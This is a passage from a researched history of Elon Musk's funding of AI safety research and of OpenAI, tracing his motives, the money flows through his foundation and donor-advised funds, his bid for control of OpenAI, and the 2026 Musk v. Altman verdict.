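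The people who defended Musk in 2014 mostly accepted that the investments themselves did no good. They argued that his interest was still valuable, because a famous industrialist had moved the public conversation from whether AI was dangerous to what kind of organisation could make it safe. One of them wrote that a report comparing DeepMind and Vicarious with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on AI safety, would have been wasted on Musk before the interview but might now persuade him. Another hoped that his fear, even if it came from "Terminator", would lead him to give money to that institute or something similar. Within a year he had given $10 million for research on AI safety, though to a different nonprofit.

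## The gifts to the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. He was already advising a similar organisation, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. CSER wrote in a notice about his October 2014 warning to MIT students that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago".

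### A letter that DeepMind's founders signed

The gift followed a conference on the future of AI that FLI held in Puerto Rico that month. According to CSER (2015), Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER. Like Musk, he had been a shareholder in DeepMind, and he had sat on its board until the sale.

The conference produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter supporting it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed, including Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and both founders of Vicarious. The longer list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also includes Luke Nosek, who had tried with Musk to stop the DeepMind sale, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who co-founded OpenAI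 with Musk that December.

The founders of DeepMind and Vicarious signed the letter, and they were five of the ten authors listed when AI Magazine printed it (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who drafted the priorities paper, also thanked Hassabis and Vicarious's Dileep George for their feedback. Supporting the letter required little of the founders, since it recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not suggest that anyone slow down.

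Musk explained his donation in FLI's announcement, which Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed. He did not mention DeepMind, Vicarious or his investments.

FLI opened the programme to applicants from any country and reserved most of the money for technical research, with the rest for fields such as law, economics and ethics. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the call for proposals that followed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". It set aside another $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge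 University research* (2015) describes a grant of £1 million, about the same sum, to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER. Some of the programme's money went to a centre that Musk advised. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, also contributed to the programme.

No known document or testimony attributes the FLI gift to Musk's stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious. The closest evidence is his Edge.org email from two months earlier, which suggests that what he had seen at DeepMind made him more worried about AI. That worry might well have led him to fund safety research, but he had other reasons to worry. He had tweeted about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, according to CSER's notice about his MIT talk. His proceeds from the DeepMind sale would probably have covered the gift twice, but there is no evidence that he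 set that money aside for it.

The gift paid for research that DeepMind's founders had publicly endorsed, so it was not a move against DeepMind either, however bitter Musk still was about the sale. By the end of the year, though, he was backing a competitor, OpenAI.

### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk in May 2015 about starting an AI laboratory. If nobody could stop AI from being developed, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), the judge used the same words to describe what the founders had concluded after months of discussion. In the summer of 2015, Musk and Altman met Sutskever, the software engineer Greg Brockman and others over dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park,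 California. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman founded OpenAI that December.

The founders designed OpenAI as the reverse of Google, a nonprofit that would share its technology so that no single company could keep the benefits to itself. Musk wrote in 2023 that he chose the name "Open" AI for this reason and that he wanted a "counterweight to Google", according to Fortune (2023). However, the founding certificate committed OpenAI to open-sourcing its technology for the public benefit only "when applicable", which left the founders free to keep things secret.

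Musk's emails show that he measured OpenAI against DeepMind from the start. In the "extreme mental stress" email of February 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind announced that its Go program had beaten the European champion, he told Brockman to offer researchers more money because otherwise DeepMind would beat OpenAI. He was plainly writing as a competitor, but he also wanted to win because he objected to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a later email he wrote that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because its staff felt less urgency.

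In September 2017, Musk's co-founders Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that he was worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they were too. For the same reason, they argued, OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Their message is good evidence of Musk's motive because they wrote it years before the lawsuit, to someone who could have corrected them.

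These emails connect the OpenAI gifts to DeepMind much more directly than any evidence connects the FLI gift to it, but they do not mention Musk's old shares. He could have feared a Google-owned DeepMind without ever investing in it, as Altman apparently did. The investment probably mattered because it brought him closer to Hassabis and gave him a personal interest in the sale to Google. He also heard DeepMind's plans at the oversight board's meeting in August 2015, but he had already discussed a rival laboratory with Altman.

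Fear of DeepMind also doesn't explain why the gifts stopped. Musk made his last quarterly payment in 2017, during an argument with his co-founders, when he was as worried about DeepMind as ever. By December 2018 he was paying only OpenAI's rent, and that month he told them that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

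Musk gave a simpler explanation when he testified to the jury on 28 April 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word, usually spelled "speciesist", here means someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk said that Page had predicted an AI utopia and used the word when Musk objected that Page was not taking the risks seriously.

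Musk placed this conversation in 2015, as Metz and colleagues do, and not in 2013, as Isaacson does.

If Isaacson is right, the quarrel came before Musk tried to stop the DeepMind sale, donated to FLI and founded OpenAI, and could have contributed to all three, though he did not found OpenAI until two and a half years after the quarrel. If the quarrel happened in July 2015, it cannot have caused the attempt to stop the sale or the FLI gift. It would also have come about two months after Altman's email, so it may have made Musk more determined to build a rival to Google, but it did not give him the idea.

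The later date is better supported, because Musk gave it under oath and it matches the Times history. But he was recalling the argument eleven years later, and he stood to gain from a story in which OpenAI was founded to protect humanity rather than out of business rivalry. He and Page were also close friends who talked about AI repeatedly, so they may have had much the same argument in both years.

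If Page first called Musk a speciesist in 2015, the DeepMind sale is more important to the story. Musk would already have distrusted Page for some other reason when he tried to stop the sale, and the insult would have confirmed an opinion he had held for a year and a half.

### Where the money came from

Musk wrote in March 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $100 million. The judge put the total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. The remaining $25 million or so fits five of his quarterly payments of $5 million. The Associated Press says he gave the whole $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, but those dates can apply only to the quarterly gifts, because he kept paying the rent until September 2020.

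Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at $133.2 million, which makes Musk's share about 29 percent. When OpenAI launched, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion.

Musk's cash reached OpenAI only indirectly. Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, used nearly two decades of tax filings to trace the Musk Foundation's role. The foundation had only $57,000 left in 2015. The next year Musk gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares, and it began to make large grants.

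The foundation paid $10 million to YC.org, a charity set up by Y Combinator. YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, so it accepted donations for OpenAI until the tax authorities recognised OpenAI as a charity. The foundation also put $50 million into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Vanguard received $37.8 million of this, according to InfluenceWatch's account of the foundation's 2016 filing. The funds then paid OpenAI on Musk's advice.

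If YC.org passed along the full $10 million, the other $28 million came from the donor-advised funds. That would leave about $22 million of the foundation's $50 million for other causes. The foundation's filings do not show where that money went, because they list only the funds as recipients.

In the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue over donations he had not made, because YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity had owned the money before OpenAI received it. The judge disagreed, because Musk had recommended the payments, the charities had carried them out, and neither side could name a case in which a charity had refused.

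How Musk paid FLI is less clear. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* says the foundation donated the $10 million in 2015, but Coren's figures make this very unlikely. The foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015, or about $6.9 million in total. From 2016 to 2018 it distributed $65 million, of which $60 million went to YC.org and the two donor-advised funds, leaving too little for a $10 million grant.

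Inside Philanthropy may have credited the foundation with a gift that Musk made himself. FLI's notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), names Musk as the donor and calls the gift a pledge, so he may have paid it in instalments, some possibly from the donor-advised funds after 2016. Musk probably paid most or all of it personally or through a donor-advised fund, but the available filings are not enough to confirm this.

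### Control of OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that building AGI would cost more than they could raise in donations, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. According to a timeline published by OpenAI, Musk also wanted a for-profit company, created one, and demanded majority ownership and full control. The other founders refused in September 2017. In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla, and in February he left the board.

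Musk admitted in court that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said that his share would have shrunk as new investors joined, as it had at Tesla. OpenAI answered that he never guaranteed that he would give up his majority. Its lawyers also questioned him about emails from before the founding in which he considered whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better. These emails weaken his claim that the nonprofit form was essential to him from the beginning.

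But other evidence supports Musk's side. On 20 September 2017 he told the others to commit to the nonprofit or leave and start something of their own, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" for funding their start-up for free. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave similar assurances, but his private notes from that autumn show he was considering a for-profit company without Musk. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and elsewhere asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

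OpenAI later published a longer version of the notes from 6 November to show that Musk's lawyers had quoted them selectively. The founders are less decided in this version. Sutskever says he somewhat prefers a for-profit but could be happy in a nonprofit, and Altman wants Musk to stay on board. This makes it less likely that they had a settled plan to deceive Musk, though it doesn't explain away what Brockman wrote about stealing the nonprofit.

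Musk could have demanded control of OpenAI and still sincerely feared DeepMind. He may have believed that AGI would be dangerous if Page controlled it but safe if he did, which would also explain why he had tried to buy DeepMind. His co-founders seem to have seen him this way, since they accepted that he feared a dictatorship but would not give him the power to create one. His demand does make it harder to describe the $38 million as purely a gift for safety, because he was funding a laboratory that he co-chaired and hoped to control.

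### The verdict and Musk's second thoughts

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine-member jury in *Musk v. Altman* found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, without deciding any of this. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue from the time he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he had to show that he could not have known of it before August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors believed he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

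OpenAI had plenty of evidence for an earlier date. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS. Because the case was decided on timing, the court made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him or on why he gave the money.

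Two months later Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total hold on AI, and that the plan may have had the opposite effect. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he believed that OpenAI, and then Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow. He had started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

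He was probably right about the effect, although his money was a small part of it. Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and early 2023, more than 300 times what Musk had given. But Musk donated earlier, when OpenAI had no product to sell and was trying to hire researchers whom Google could easily pay more.
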